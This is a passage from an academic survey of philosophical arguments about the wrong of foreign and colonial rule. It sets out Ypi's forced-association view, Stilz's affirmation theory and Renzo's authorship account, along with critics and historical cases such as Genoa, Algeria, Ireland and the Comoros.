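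Estlund's question is a problem for native rulers too. Macías Nguema had no better answer to it than a Spanish governor would have had, at least after he abolished elections. So the point shows that competence alone does not give someone the right to rule, but it does not explain why foreign rule would be worse than equally unaccountable native rule.

### Whether good government wins acceptance

Hechter, a sociologist, argues in *Legitimating Alien Rule* (2015) that people come to regard foreign rulers as legitimate to the extent that government is effective and fair. It is effective when people have access to a growing economy and plenty of public services that suit their culture, and fair when rulers follow just procedures. But Hechter (2014), in *Conclusion*, writes that the record of alien rulers is often "lamentable" and expects those who rule to exploit to meet resistance, often nationalist.

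One of his cases is China's customs service. In 1854, while rebels held the old city of Shanghai, Chinese officials agreed to let foreigners supervise customs collection there. The arrangement grew into a national service. Robert Hart, an Ulsterman, led it for almost half a century, and his mostly British senior staff collected the duties honestly and gave the imperial government a reliable income. Hart insisted that the service was Chinese.

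The honest collection of duties by China's foreign-run customs service benefited foreigners as well as Chinese. Treaties that China had signed after losing wars kept its tariff at about five percent, and by the early twentieth century foreign creditors had first claim on the revenue. In 1927 the government in Beijing dismissed Francis Aglen, who had succeeded Robert Hart as head of the service, because he would not collect a new surtax. It is hard to say how much Chinese officials accepted the service because it was fair and how much because they could not have removed it without a confrontation.

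Hechter's comparison of Taiwan with Korea is closer to a test, because Japan governed both. It took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. In March 1919 Koreans demonstrated for independence across the country, and Japanese forces killed hundreds of them, or several thousand by Korean accounts. By then Taiwan had seen its last large armed revolt, except for an Indigenous uprising in 1930, and the main campaign of the 1920s petitioned Tokyo for a Taiwanese parliament. In a 2009 article with Ioana Matesan and Chris Hale, Hechter argues that Taiwan resisted less because Japan left its elites more opportunities and governed it more fairly.

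Other differences between the two countries could explain much of the contrast. Koreans had had their own kings for centuries, while Taiwan had been an outlying part of the Qing empire, so only the Koreans lost a state. Japan had also crushed armed resistance in Taiwan, killing about 12,000 "bandits" between 1898 and 1902 by the colonial government's own count. A population may stay quiet because it is satisfied or because it remembers how earlier rebels were treated. Many Taiwanese also came to view Japanese rule more kindly after Chinese Nationalist troops killed thousands of islanders in 1947.

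Hechter helped to test part of the theory in a laboratory, away from the influence of history. Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues (2016), in *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers*, gave American and Israeli college students either native or alien rulers and measured how far the students complied. The design separated foreignness from a ruler's other characteristics. They complied less with alien rulers, and giving those rulers the power to punish did not close the gap.

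College students in an experiment have much less at stake than a colonized people, and compliance is only a rough sign of legitimacy. The result also does not refute Hechter, since he claims that foreign rulers can earn acceptance, not that they start with as much as native rulers. But it weakens the competence argument. Governments need people to pay taxes, report crimes and vaccinate their children. If people cooperate less with foreigners, an equally able foreign government will get worse results, and a more able one may lose some of its advantage.

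Acceptance is also not enough to give a government the right to rule. People may accept a government because they are used to it or have never heard of an alternative. Hechter's theory predicts whether foreign rule will last without revolt, but his evidence cannot settle whether it wrongs the people who put up with it.

### Genoa's hired governors

Hechter's other main case is medieval Genoa. In the 1190s, after years of fighting between the city's leading families, the Genoese began to hire an outsider, called a *podestà*, to govern them, usually for a year. He brought his own judges and soldiers. According to the economic historian Avner Greif, the podestà could not marry a Genoese woman, buy property in the city or do business there. The city paid him well, and he had to leave at the end of his term, after officials had examined his conduct.

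Greif explains that this kept the peace because the podestà had enough soldiers to tip the balance against any family that attacked another, but too few to seize the city. A Genoese governor would have belonged to one side or been related to it. Being foreign was therefore part of the podestà's competence, an advantage of foreign officials that Mill overlooked when he listed their disadvantages.

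The podestà's rule was alien by Hechter's definition, but not by the test of whom officials answer to, because he answered to Genoa. He would have been a foreign ruler, even with the same skills, if Milan had sent him. Hiring him avoided most of the problems with the Bureau's foresters. His pay and reputation depended on the people he governed, and they could replace a bad choice the next year. Genoa could also answer Estlund's question, because the city had made him boss for a fixed time and on terms it had written.

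As in any job application, competence gave the Genoese a reason to choose one candidate over another, but gave the candidate no claim against them if they refused. That seems to be the sound part of the competence argument. The argument would support the international market in government services that Hechter has speculated about, provided that its customers could cancel.

Genoa is a less helpful example when we ask who hires the outsider. The leading families dominated the councils, and most Genoese had no say in choosing a podestà. A contract between an elite and a foreign governor can look much like Brunei's grant of Sarawak to James Brooke, except that Brooke's family ruled for a century. The Genoese could at least change the arrangement themselves. In 1257 a popular revolt made a local man, Guglielmo Boccanegra, captain of the people, and the city went on hiring podestàs to serve under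 him.

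## Colonial rule as association on unequal terms

Genoa set the terms on which its podestàs governed and could choose not to hire another. Colonial subjects had no such power, and in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) Ypi argues that this is what makes colonial rule wrong. She holds that a colonizer and the people it rules form a single political association, but the colonized have no equal part in creating it and usually none in running it. If she is right, officials cannot remove the wrong by governing better, because the terms of the association would still be unequal.

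### Leaving out nations and land

Ypi wants an argument against colonialism that also works for people who think it wrong but reject the nationalist view that each cultural group has a claim to govern itself. She does not try to refute that view. She grants at the end that readers who accept neither her reasons nor the nationalists' may have to conclude that colonialism was not wrong.

She spends longer on another common explanation, that colonizers violated other peoples' rights over territory. She objects that the main theories of such rights have also been used to defend colonization. John Locke held that people come to own land by working it, so hunters might own the deer they killed but not the forest. One could correct Locke by counting hunting as a use of land, but his theory would still require owners to leave enough for others. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel similarly argued that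 hunting peoples took up more land than they needed and had no grounds to complain when crowded Europeans settled on part of it.

Other theorists, including Buchanan, give territorial rights to whichever state secures justice in a place. On this view, conquering an unjust state does not violate its territorial rights, because it has none. A more modest view protects people's interest in staying where they have built their lives. Ypi answers that this interest does not explain who should make the laws there, since a foreign power could let everyone stay and still take over the government.

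### Equality in forming and in running an association

Ypi starts instead from Immanuel Kant, who held that anyone may visit a foreign country and offer to trade or form political ties with its people. Kant nevertheless thought China and Japan wise to restrict European traders, because Europeans had conquered the places they claimed to be visiting. On her reading, the Europeans did no wrong by coming, but they did wrong in how they dealt with the people they met. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

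1. When two peoples come into contact, their claims to land, passage and trade may conflict, and neither may settle the conflict alone.
2. They therefore have a duty to set up common institutions to settle it, which may be as limited as a few rules of trade.
3. Such institutions are just only if everyone under them has an equal part, both in creating them and in running them.
4. Colonizers create the institutions by themselves, and usually run them by themselves too.
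5. So colonial rule wrongs the people under it.

The second step also binds the residents, who might do wrong by refusing a fair offer. But the newcomers still need the residents' consent, which they may not obtain by force. If Lina refuses to discuss terms with Susan, Susan may not beat her until she talks, because Lina would then not have an equal part in any agreement they reached.

Requiring consent seems to condemn every ordinary state too. Ypi replies that citizens are like children, who did not choose their family but will one day help to run it, whereas colonial subjects are like a person in a forced marriage. Suppose your parents marry you to a drunkard, regret it, and then force you to marry someone kinder and richer. The new husband is better, but you still had no say. So for her, benevolent foreign rule is wrong even when it replaces a native tyranny, though she leaves open whether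 it might sometimes be the lesser evil.

Consent obtained by deception does not count either. In 1840 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with a representative of Queen Victoria. The English text said they gave up all the powers of sovereignty, while the Māori text said they gave up "the government over their land" and the Queen promised to protect their chieftainship. Ypi rejects cultural distance as an excuse for such treaties, because William Penn's colonists in Pennsylvania employed go-betweens who learned the customs of the Lenape and the Susquehannock and negotiated successfully with both.

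Her account also explains how the wrong can end without independence. Guadeloupe and Martinique are still part of France, but their people are full citizens and are represented in both houses of the French parliament, and she thinks no injustice continues there. Ireland is harder for her account to explain, since equal terms at Westminster did not stop most of the Irish from regarding their country as a colony.

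### Individuals or a group

Valentini applies her distinction between a people as individuals and a people as a collective agent to Ypi's account. She argues that Ypi moves between the two meanings, and that neither supports Ypi's conclusion.

Applied to individuals, the principle would forbid anyone to control a person without that person's voluntary consent. But a police officer may stop an assault whether or not the attacker agrees, and a state may keep enforcing fair laws against someone who would consent only to laws that let him do as he liked. The principle would also make the present governments of Spain and the Netherlands wrong in the same way as their empires.

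Valentini looks in Ypi's text for a weaker test than consent. One possible test is that all citizens have an equal capacity to change the law, but no state meets this, since an American president can change far more than a voter can. Equal legal rights are a more realistic test, but the Canadians keep those rights after Sweden's takeover, which Ypi would still condemn. Another possible test is that the laws follow the will of the people under them, but every democracy fails this whenever a majority outvotes a minority. Requiring only that people endorse their membership of the state doesn't help, because Sweden would then be a colonial power over even a handful of Swedish anarchists.

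The wrong might instead be done to the group, on the principle that nobody may take control of a political group against its will. But a tyranny's officials might oppose a takeover that its subjects would welcome. To call that takeover wrong because the tyranny objects, we would have to care about the state apart from what it does for anyone in it. One could limit the principle to groups that treat their members reasonably justly. That would condemn Sweden's takeover of Canada but permit the takeover of an unjust state, which Ypi says is also wrong. To explain why, she has to turn back to the individuals on whom the new rulers impose their terms.

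Valentini concludes that there is no procedural wrong in colonialism as such. Our unease about Sweden may be a mistake, or takeovers may wrong people whose institutions are reasonably just. Such people may have an interest in institutions of their own making, which Stilz defends, or an interest in others respecting the rules they accept. Skipping a queue in Britain is disrespectful for the second reason, although queues are only a convention. But like their colonizers, many colonized societies were probably not reasonably just, so neither interest would explain what was wrong with most real colonial rule. That leaves the familiar wrongs, such as violence, exploitation and unequal status under the law. On this view, benevolent foreign rule without these features wrongs nobody unless it displaces reasonably just institutions.

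This objection succeeds against a requirement of individual consent but is weaker against the comparison with forced marriage. The police officer may act without consent because someone has to stop the attacker, but Canada already had police, so Sweden cannot use the same excuse. The comparison fits Canadians alive at the takeover, but their children, born with equal votes in the enlarged state, are like children in any other family. If the enlarged state really treats them equally, the wrong seems to end within a generation or two.

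Ypi also does not need to identify a wrong that occurs only in colonialism. She groups colonialism with apartheid and the oppression of minorities as related wrongs, and says it differs only because the parties are separate peoples with separate territories. She could therefore accept Renzo's point that forced association covers annexation too.

### The colonized taken together

Van Wietmarschen (2018), in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*, replies that Valentini overlooks the possibility that a colonizer stands in an unequal relation to the people it rules taken together, rather than to each of them separately or to a group with a will of its own. Many relations work like this. For example, fifty demonstrators can surround a town hall, although none surrounds it alone and they may belong to no organization.

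This reading seems to avoid both objections. Swedish anarchists may reject the Swedish state, but Swedes taken together control it, so it is not a colonial power over them. A tyrant's wish to keep his state does not matter either, because his subjects taken together are not the state.

Van Wietmarschen accepts that his proposal raises new questions about what the wrong is, including which people to consider together. English members far outnumbered Irish ones at Westminster, so the Irish as a group could not control the laws they lived under, however equal each Irish voter was. This collective lack of control explains the Irish complaint better than individual rights do. But farmers in most industrial countries also lack such control as a group, and nobody thinks they live under colonial rule. To distinguish the Irish from the farmers, we need to know what makes a group of individuals a people,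 which Ypi assumes her readers already know.

The case of Sweden and Canada raises another difficulty. Canadians outnumber Swedes by about four to one, so with equal votes they would have most of the power in the enlarged state. The only remaining inequality is that Swedes alone decided on the union. The reading gives a stronger objection to a benevolent foreign government that denies its subjects the vote, since they have no control over it even collectively. But a native despot's subjects have no control either, so neither this test nor Estlund's question can show that rule by foreigners is worse than rule by a native despot.

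### Putting land back

Ypi treats a people's attachment to its land as a preference that fair institutions should take into account, much as you might buy a red scarf for a friend who likes red clothes without thinking that red is better than other colours. Moore objects that accounts like this one leave out the taking of land, which Indigenous peoples in settler countries name among the main wrongs done to them. She argues that the broad use of the word "colonialism", which covers British India as well as Australia, hides a wrong that was central only where settlers came in large numbers.

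Settlers can commit this wrong without expelling anyone. Moore explains that people organize their lives around particular rivers and hunting grounds, and need control over them to keep their way of life from changing suddenly against their will. One family of newcomers hardly affects this control, but a hundred thousand families might, just as any one runner would win by running faster but not all of them would. A benevolent foreign government that sent only a few officials would take no land in this sense. Moore would still object to it because its subjects could not see the government as their own, but she treats that as a separate wrong.

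Ferguson and Veneziani (2020), in *Territorial rights and colonial wrongs*, defend the older view that colonizers violated rights the inhabitants had acquired over their land. They include the rights to make laws there and to trade freely, so a colonizer could violate these rights without taking any land. They agree with Valentini that no wrong is unique to colonialism, but they think every case of colonialism involves this one. They write mainly about actual colonialism, so they do not directly settle the imaginary case of the benevolent ruler. But if a people's right to its land includes the right to make laws there, honest foreign officials violate it too.

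The philosopher Cara Nine finds a gap in Ypi's account without appealing to territorial rights. In her example, as Weltman reports it, Val and Adrien have agreed to build a cinema on a piece of land. A newcomer then arrives, and if he must have an equal say, he can reopen their agreement and perhaps block the cinema. A large group of newcomers could likewise reopen a whole country's decisions about how to use its land, and on Ypi's view the residents would do wrong by refusing a fair offer to associate with them. Nine concludes that settlers who came peacefully and negotiated fairly could take over much of a country without violating Ypi's principles. She would give moral weight to the obligations that residents already owe each other, so that outsiders may not override them, however good their intentions.

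Weltman replies that this solution protects states that settlement created. On Nine's view, it would be wrong for Germany to colonize Guatemala now because Guatemalans have their own political association. But that association grew out of the Spanish conquest, which she also thinks was wrong. She could say that time or reparations have corrected the old injustice, but few countries have made reparations, and she has argued elsewhere that the original inhabitants keep a claim to sovereignty. If the original inhabitants had to share sovereignty with the colonists' descendants, residents would again face the conflicting obligations that she wanted to prevent. Or she could protect only just associations, which would leave countries that have not made amends open to new colonizers. Weltman would rather accept the gap in Ypi's account. He thinks that if he were starving, he could start a potato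 farm on land that others were using to grow peonies, and he would judge larger cases the same way, by whether they make the world more just.

The difficulty seems less serious than he thinks, because a flawed claim can still hold against third parties. In 1722 an English court held that a chimney sweep's boy who had found a jewel had a better claim to it than anyone except its rightful owner. Likewise, the conquest may give Maya Guatemalans a claim against the Guatemalan state, but it gives Germany none. This answers the worry about new colonizers but leaves open how the existing state and the Maya should divide power. Nine's appeal to existing obligations probably cannot settle that, since both sides have such obligations.

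### A treaty with no alternative

Suppose a small kingdom has lost two harvests and cannot borrow. A strong state offers to feed its people and, from then on, to run its finances, police and foreign relations honestly. The strong state makes no threat, and both sides understand the terms in the same way. The royal council debates the offer by its own customs and accepts because nobody else will help. Something close to this happened in southern Africa when Moshoeshoe, the king of the Basotho, asked for British protection while he was losing a war with the Boers of the Orange Free State. Britain annexed his country in 1868 and handed it to the Cape Colony three years later without consulting the Basotho.

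Ypi would probably condemn the treaty, but mainly for its terms. She objects to bargains that exploit dependence, but her examples are goods such as alcohol and guns, which Europeans had introduced, whereas the strong state did not cause the bad harvests. The lasting problem is that the kingdom's people have no say in the new government, and the council's signature does not change that. As the Basotho found, people in that position can't stop their rulers from changing the arrangement later. If the treaty gave the kingdom's people votes and seats, as Guadeloupe has, she would have much less to object to. She could also blame the strong state for offering nothing better, since she thinks peoples who deal with each other owe each other fair terms.

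On Valentini's view, it is hard to find anything wrong with the signing, because the kingdom agreed as a group and its subjects had never individually consented to their king either. She could criticize the resulting government if it gives the kingdom's people a lower legal status than the strong state's own citizens. Subjects whom the king had denied equal status would have had the same complaint against him.

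If we consider the subjects as a group, as van Wietmarschen suggests, the council's signature does not settle the matter, because the council is not the people. After the treaty, the people cannot change the rules they live under, even by acting together. But if the king had ruled alone, they could not change the rules before the treaty either, and they have lost only a ruler who lived among them and whom they might one day have forced to share power.

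Moore would ask whether the people can see the new government as their own, and a treaty accepted out of hunger is weak evidence that they do. She would object more strongly if the treaty opened the country to settlers, since a kingdom that was in no position to refuse the treaty could hardly limit their number afterwards. Nine's objection would depend on smaller matters, such as who may graze cattle on which hillside and which villages must maintain a shared canal. If the strong state leaves these arrangements alone, she would have little to object to. If it lets newcomers reopen them, she could object even though the council had signed willingly.

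## Self-determination as making one's own institutions

A king who rules alone gives his subjects no more say than a foreign protector would. Many people would still expect the subjects to mind if a protector replaced him, and Stilz tries to explain why they would be right to mind. She compares three theories of why the colonial powers had to leave. On the instrumental theory, they had to leave because they governed unjustly, and on the democratic theory, because they gave their subjects no vote. She prefers an associative theory, on which they had to leave because the people they ruled could not regard the government as their own work.

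### Takers and makers

Stilz objects that the instrumental theory treats citizens only as "takers", who receive protection and services from their institutions, and overlooks that they are also "makers", with an interest in deciding together how to order their common life. For example, she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled her university department's hiring decision, even if he appointed the candidate she preferred. A colonial government that met Buchanan's standard for basic rights would likewise have ignored people's interest as makers, even while serving them as takers. She admits that a committed instrumentalist may deny that anything is wrong with such a government, and she writes for the many people who feel that something is wrong with it.

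The democratic theory does treat citizens as makers, but it offers them only a vote. Its defenders often argue that a state marks people as inferior when it denies them the vote. Stilz tests this argument with an imaginary case. In 2011 France supported the Libyans rebelling against Muammar Gaddafi. Suppose that it had instead removed him itself, annexed the country and governed it justly, giving former Libyans the same rights as everyone else, including the vote. Nobody in the enlarged state would be a second-class citizen, and Libyans had no real vote to lose under Gaddafi. Stilz still thinks they could claim independence. This case is harder than Sweden's takeover of Canada, because Valentini can accept that a takeover wrongs people whose institutions are reasonably just, and Gaddafi's were not.

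To meet a democrat's objection that nobody voted for the annexation, Stilz adds a referendum across France and Libya together, in which the French majority carries the proposal. Everyone has had an equal vote, but the annexation still seems wrong, because Libyans had no separate say. An individual's right to vote does not settle which electorate she should vote in. Giving a vote to everyone whom a decision affects does not help, because the annexation affects the French too, and they outnumber the Libyans by about ten to one. Stilz criticizes this principle as a basis for redrawing boundaries in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*.

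Ireland and Algeria are real cases of peoples who had the vote and still wanted to leave. From 1885 until the end of the First World War, most Irish constituencies elected members who wanted a separate Irish parliament. Stilz grants that the Irish and the Algerians might have settled their remaining grievances through the ballot, so if the vote were all that mattered, neither would have had a claim to leave. Ireland is the better test because the instrumental theory can already explain the Algerians' claim. They received equal votes during a war in which the French army tortured prisoners.

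### What affirmation requires

Stilz takes from Hegel the idea that freedom has an objective and a subjective side. People are objectively free when institutions protect their basic rights. They are subjectively free when they experience upholding those institutions as their own activity, not as something an alien power makes them do. From this she derives two conditions for legitimate rule, minimal justice and affirmation. Minimal justice requires the state to protect everyone's security, subsistence, and freedom to form and express political opinions, but it does not require full democracy. Affirmation requires that citizens, by and large, actually value their political cooperation with one another. It is weaker than individual consent, because a few dissenters do not defeat it, but it is not enough that people would have good reason to affirm the state if they thought about it.

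Stilz uses the philosopher Christopher Kutz's theory of joint action to explain what citizens do together. In Kutz's theory, people act jointly when each sees what he does as his part in something the group is doing, and they are aware of each other's intentions. Paying taxes or voting would make little sense to someone who did not expect others to do the same. Even owning a house is largely a matter of other people recognizing it as yours. Ordinary citizens, as well as officials, therefore help to sustain the state. But they do much of this under threat of punishment, so Stilz asks whether they would affirm their part in it when free to say otherwise.

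This partly answers the doubt about whether millions of strangers can be related as Renzo and his wife are. The strangers need not know each other, as long as they knowingly play their parts. But drivers who keep to one side of the road also play their parts in a joint scheme, and few of them would feel wronged if an equally good scheme replaced it. Stilz accepts that some people see their state this way. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a government to his dealings with a life insurance company. A tourist in Brazil needs the country to have laws, but she could obey Argentine laws just as well if Argentina annexed it. A Brazilian who values what he and his fellow citizens have made would lose something that equally good Argentine laws could not replace.

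Stilz expects that most citizens would protest strongly even against a benevolent annexation. She concedes that the objection to a reformed empire would be much weaker if most people were like Einstein, so her theory depends partly on what most people are like. The history of anticolonial movements seems to support her expectation, though some people join such protests because they do not believe the annexer's promises. She also gives a practical reason to value affirmation that applies even to people like Einstein. Rulers without it need more force, and the riots and repression that follow harm everyone, including those who preferred the foreign government.

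Stilz thinks any reason to restore Hawaii's independence had lapsed by the time of the vote on statehood, because the plantation owners had lost their political power and discrimination against Hawaiians had eased. In Ireland and Algeria, better government did not win people over. She compares the Irish and Algerians to the wife of a former alcoholic, who may reasonably want to leave although her husband is now sober, loving and sorry. She calls alienation warranted when it comes from a history like theirs. In her view, Scots and Quebeckers have no recent history of serious oppression, but many of them persistently want a different kind of politics from the majority in Britain or Canada. She considers this a weaker reason for new borders, and a federal arrangement might be enough to address it.

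Stilz holds that even an alienated people has a claim to its own state only if it already has representative institutions or a movement that can speak for it, and only if it could establish a minimally just government. She thinks the claim must also be weighed against risks such as civil war, and she does not infer from it a right to take territory by force. In a later interview with Morales-Gálvez, in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, she adds rightful occupancy to basic justice and self-determination as a condition of legitimate rule. This partly answers Moore's complaint that accounts of colonialism leave out the taking of land.

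### Renzo on authorship

Stilz concludes that the wrong of colonial rule can occur where there was no colony. Renzo starts from a similar picture of citizens acting together but looks for a wrong unique to colonial rule. He first tries to repair Ypi's idea of forced association, which Valentini thinks would condemn every state. Renzo suggests that colonizers rule people against their will, which is different from ruling them without their consent. Most French people never consented to the French state but willingly take part in it, while most Algerians rejected it.

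Renzo then gives up even the repaired version, because it cannot distinguish colonialism from Russia's annexation of Crimea. Russia held a referendum there after its troops had taken control, and reported that 96.77 percent had voted to join. Few outsiders trusted the figure, and the association was as forced as any colonial one. Yet Renzo reported in 2019 that no commentator had called the annexation colonial.

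Renzo's own account distinguishes acting from being the author of one's actions. A person in a coma cannot act at all. A person under hypnosis can act, but the hypnotist has made the decisions. Renzo thinks annexation resembles the coma, because the annexed people no longer has institutions through which it can act as a group, and its members vote, if they can, as part of the other state. He compares colonial rule to hypnosis, because the colonized still cooperate as a distinct community, paying its taxes and obeying its laws, while outsiders decide what those laws are.

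This also applies where the colonizer leaves much of the governing to local rulers. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, set up a system of native authorities and said he wanted local people to begin taking part in their own government. Renzo thinks this was unrealistic, but that British rule would have wronged Tanganyikans even if Cameron's hope had come true. Under British authority, their decisions would still have been partly Britain's, just as the acts of a half-hypnotized person are partly the hypnotist's.

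Renzo adds that colonialism requires the colonizer to control the colony through legal authority. A foreign power that bribes a president or rigs an election does wrong, but the victim country keeps its right to object, while a colony has no recognized claim against interference and cannot make its own treaties. Renzo also holds that a country that gives in to a threat has made its own choice, although someone has wrongly limited its options. Similarly, if a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your employer's safe, you still decide to open it, though under duress, whereas if he hypnotizes you, the decision is his.

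The difference between colonial rule and annexation is less clear in practice. Sweden's imagined takeover of Canada gives Canadians a vote in one enlarged state, so it seems to be an annexation. France made the same change in Algeria, but hardly anyone would say that Algeria therefore stopped being a colony. Renzo allows for borderline cases and leaves them to historians. His appeal to how people talk about Crimea has also weakened, because many writers have called Russian rule colonial since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In any case, he thinks that both colonial rule and forcible annexation undermine a people's power to determine itself.

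### Affirmation that rulers produce

If rule is legitimate only when its subjects affirm it, rulers have a reason to manufacture that affirmation. In September 1958 the French army supervised a vote in Algeria on a new French constitution. By the official count, about 96 percent approved it, although the main independence movement, the FLN, had called for a boycott. Less than four years later, Algerians voted almost unanimously for independence. Stilz gives no weight to support that comes from fear or indoctrination, which is partly why she counts affirmation only where people have freedom of speech and association.

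Renzo gives examples of deeper manipulation. He describes how France offered full citizenship to Africans in Senegal who took up French religion, customs and ways of thinking, so that their votes would bring French wishes into local politics. He also quotes Fanon's account of a camp in Algeria where guards broke prisoners physically and made them shout for hours that they did not belong to the FLN. The aim was to change who these people were, not simply to make them give in to a threat.

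The harder case involves no violence. People often adjust their wishes to what they can get. A benevolent foreign government might run good schools, allow free newspapers and find after fifty years that most of its subjects sincerely approved of it. Discounting their approval because the schools had shaped it would leave hardly any legitimate state, since every state's schools shape loyalty. French teachers, for example, once punished children for speaking Breton, and most of those children's descendants are content to be French.

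Stilz can reply that approval counts when people have been free to hear and argue for the alternatives, and she favours repeated votes with a high turnout. The Hawaiian ballot fell short of this standard because it left out independence. The standard should also apply to people who reject foreign rule. The FLN killed Algerians who worked with the French, so not all public hostility to France was freely expressed either. Stilz's theory can explain why foreign rule is wrong while a people rejects it. But if they freely came to approve of it, the theory would leave no objection, even with the foreigners still in power.

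### Bad native governments

If affirmation matters, subjects who despise a native ruler have the same complaint as colonial subjects. Stilz accepts this and rejects Walzer's presumption of a fit between people and government wherever people cannot say what they think. Gaddafi's government was not legitimate by her standard, so it may seem that the French had nothing to respect in Libya.

In *Revolution and Intervention*, Renzo answers that the right to self-determination belongs to the people, not the state, which may exercise it for them only while it is legitimate. After the Egyptian army took power in 2013, the new regime imprisoned tens of thousands of people and may have lost any complaint of its own against an invasion, but the Egyptian people still had theirs. Similarly, in Renzo's comparison with hypnosis, a more powerful hypnotist who takes control of someone already under another's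 spell also wrongs her, because she still has an interest in deciding for herself.

Renzo allows that when oppression is so severe that people can no longer cooperate politically, outsiders may intervene to restore the conditions for cooperation. Stilz similarly thinks foreign rule can be provisionally legitimate when the likely successor would violate basic rights. She would delay independence in that case, because people cannot freely affirm a government that silences them. But she would not let the colonizer judge whether its subjects were ready, and prefers to leave that judgment and the transitional government to an impartial international body. This would fix the main fault of the mandates, although it is hard to name a body that powerful states could not influence.

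Renzo still needs to explain why a colonizer's wrong differs from a native tyrant's, since both prevent most people from shaping the laws. He says that tyranny is an internal malfunction, in which some members have gained too much influence, whereas a colonizer takes over the community from outside. He concedes that the victims may not care about this difference, and compares two people who cannot think clearly, one because someone hypnotized him and the other because he accidentally intoxicated himself. The comparison is unfair to the tyrant's subjects, who did not bring tyranny on themselves. It shows at most that the colonizer's wrong is of a different kind, not that it is worse.

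Some legitimate governments still commit injustices. Wellman, who with Altman devised the case of the American annexation of Canada, doubts that such a state has a right to do wrong. A person may be entitled to act meanly, such as by refusing a neighbour a small favour, but nobody is entitled to violate another person's rights. If a legitimate state violates someone's rights, it is not obvious why an outsider who could safely stop it should hold back. Wellman adds that self-determination could at most protect a state that wrongs its own citizens, not one that wrongs foreigners.

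Stilz (2021), in *Reply to My Critics*, answers that outsiders owe respect to a legitimate procedure, in which citizens have an important interest, even when it reaches an unjust decision. If a jury honestly acquits a guilty man, a bystander who is sure of his guilt still may not lock him up. The reply is persuasive for decisions on which reasonable people differ, but weaker for citizens whom the procedure itself treats badly, since they may gain little from having taken part. Many European states have addressed this problem by agreeing in a treaty to let an international court rule on their citizens' human rights complaints. Even if Wellman's doubt is sound, it would justify correcting only a particular injustice. An outsider who corrected one unjust Canadian law would not gain authority over the rest.

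### Minorities who never affirm

Anarchists will never affirm the state they live in, however well it treats them, but Stilz thinks this does not give them a claim to self-determination. She holds that everyone has a duty to support some just state, since without one nobody could settle property disputes or enforce rights impartially, so she gives no weight to a refusal to join any state. Anarchists also live scattered among other citizens and could not form a territorial government.

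These answers work less well for a scattered group with a history of persecution. Many Roma in Europe have as much reason as the alcoholic's wife not to identify with the states that mistreated their families, but no new border would give them a state of their own. Stilz recommends that scattered minorities inside a new state get special representation and exemptions on matters of intense concern, and the Roma could ask for the same. These measures would be worth having, but they would not give the Roma what she thinks the Irish gained in 1922.

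Minorities concentrated in one place raise the opposite difficulty, because each new border can create a new minority. Protestants in the north-east of Ireland rejected rule from Dublin as firmly as most of the Irish rejected rule from London. Catholics made up about a third of Northern Ireland's population after partition, which many never accepted. Stilz can say that redrawing borders eventually does more harm than good, and that a group claiming self-government must include its own minorities on fair terms. In 1922 the new government in Belfast instead abolished proportional representation in local elections, which had helped Catholics win seats.

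Blake's *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021) argues that Stilz is inconsistent because she gives great weight to people's wish not to share political institutions with another group when a people wants to secede, but not when citizens want to keep out immigrants. Stilz replies that what counts is the will of those who cooperate in upholding institutions, and that it counts because they have a claim against alien rule, which immigrants rarely threaten to impose. This reply seems right for ordinary immigration, but it would not apply to settlers in the numbers that worried Moore.

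Renzo treats dissenters differently. He says that French citizens who have no commitment to making decisions with other French citizens are not members of that political community, although they may still have to obey its laws. If another state colonized France, any violence it used against them would wrong them, but they would not suffer the distinctive wrong of colonial rule. On this view, a Canadian who welcomes the Swedes is wronged in this way if she still wants Canadians to decide such things together, but not if she never cared about doing so. A colonial government could exploit this answer. In 1914 Britain joined its northern and southern Nigerian territories into one colony, and few people in either territory can have been committed to making decisions with people in the other.

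### Whether a people has claims that its members lack

The annexation of Libya after a joint referendum seems to wrong the Libyans even though each of them had an equal vote. Renzo argues that it wrongs both the people and its members, but that the wrong to the people reduces to the wrong to its members, who each have an interest in deciding together. On this view, the case does not show that the claim belongs to Libya as something over and above its members, which is the kind of claim Valentini rejects.

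Stilz explains how such interests add up to a claim. One person's interest in having different institutions is too small to justify the burden that moving a border would put on everyone else, but the combined interests of a large enough group may justify it. Similarly, no single resident could demand that a city close a road to improve the air she breathes, but all the residents of the street together might. The claim belongs to the group because nobody could make it alone, but it rests entirely on the interests of individuals. It gives a tyranny's officials no right to keep out a takeover that their subjects would welcome.

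Weltman (2019), in *Helping Buchanan on Helping the Rebels*, doubts that peoples are enough like persons for Renzo's comparisons to work. Their membership changes, so it is unclear whether past decisions bind them. In 1816 Thomas Jefferson pointed out that two-thirds of the adults alive when Virginia adopted its constitution forty years earlier had since died. Peoples also have no clear boundaries. If Cyprus contains one people, its majority wants Turkish troops to leave, but if Greek and Turkish Cypriots are two peoples, one of them may not mind the troops. Since groups matter only for the sake of their members, Weltman would draw the boundaries wherever they let the most people rule themselves.

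Stilz and Renzo can agree that groups matter only for their members' sake, but they disagree with Weltman about what the members care about. If people value the particular institutions they have built with particular others, they lose something when they are moved into another self-governing group, even if they could rule themselves there too. But this reply assumes that outsiders can tell which people have built institutions together.

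David Miller argues that theories like Stilz's tacitly depend on the political identities they reject. In the case of Libya, France has abolished the country's institutions, and what still unites the former Libyans seems to be that they think of themselves as Libyans. Stilz denies that peoples exist before they cooperate politically, and she wants her theory to cover Belgium, India and Canada, which are not single cultural nations. She would count a liberation movement as the right kind of cooperation, but such a movement has to decide whom to recruit before it has any institutions, and it usually appeals to an identity. Maguire (2024), in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, accepts this reliance on identity. He holds that people of the same nation have a relationship valuable in itself, which gives them a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs.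 His view explains more easily than Stilz's why the former Libyans belong together, but less easily why Belgians do.

A vote in the Comoros, a group of islands between Mozambique and Madagascar, shows why it matters who counts as a people. In December 1974 about 95 percent of the islands' voters chose independence from France, but on the island of Mayotte nearly two-thirds voted to remain French. France kept Mayotte, and in 1976 the UN General Assembly condemned it for occupying part of Comorian territory. If the Comorians were one people, France ignored their decision, but if the people of Mayotte were a separate people, expelling France would have imposed on them a government that most of them had voted against.

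## Recognition, humiliation and psychological harm

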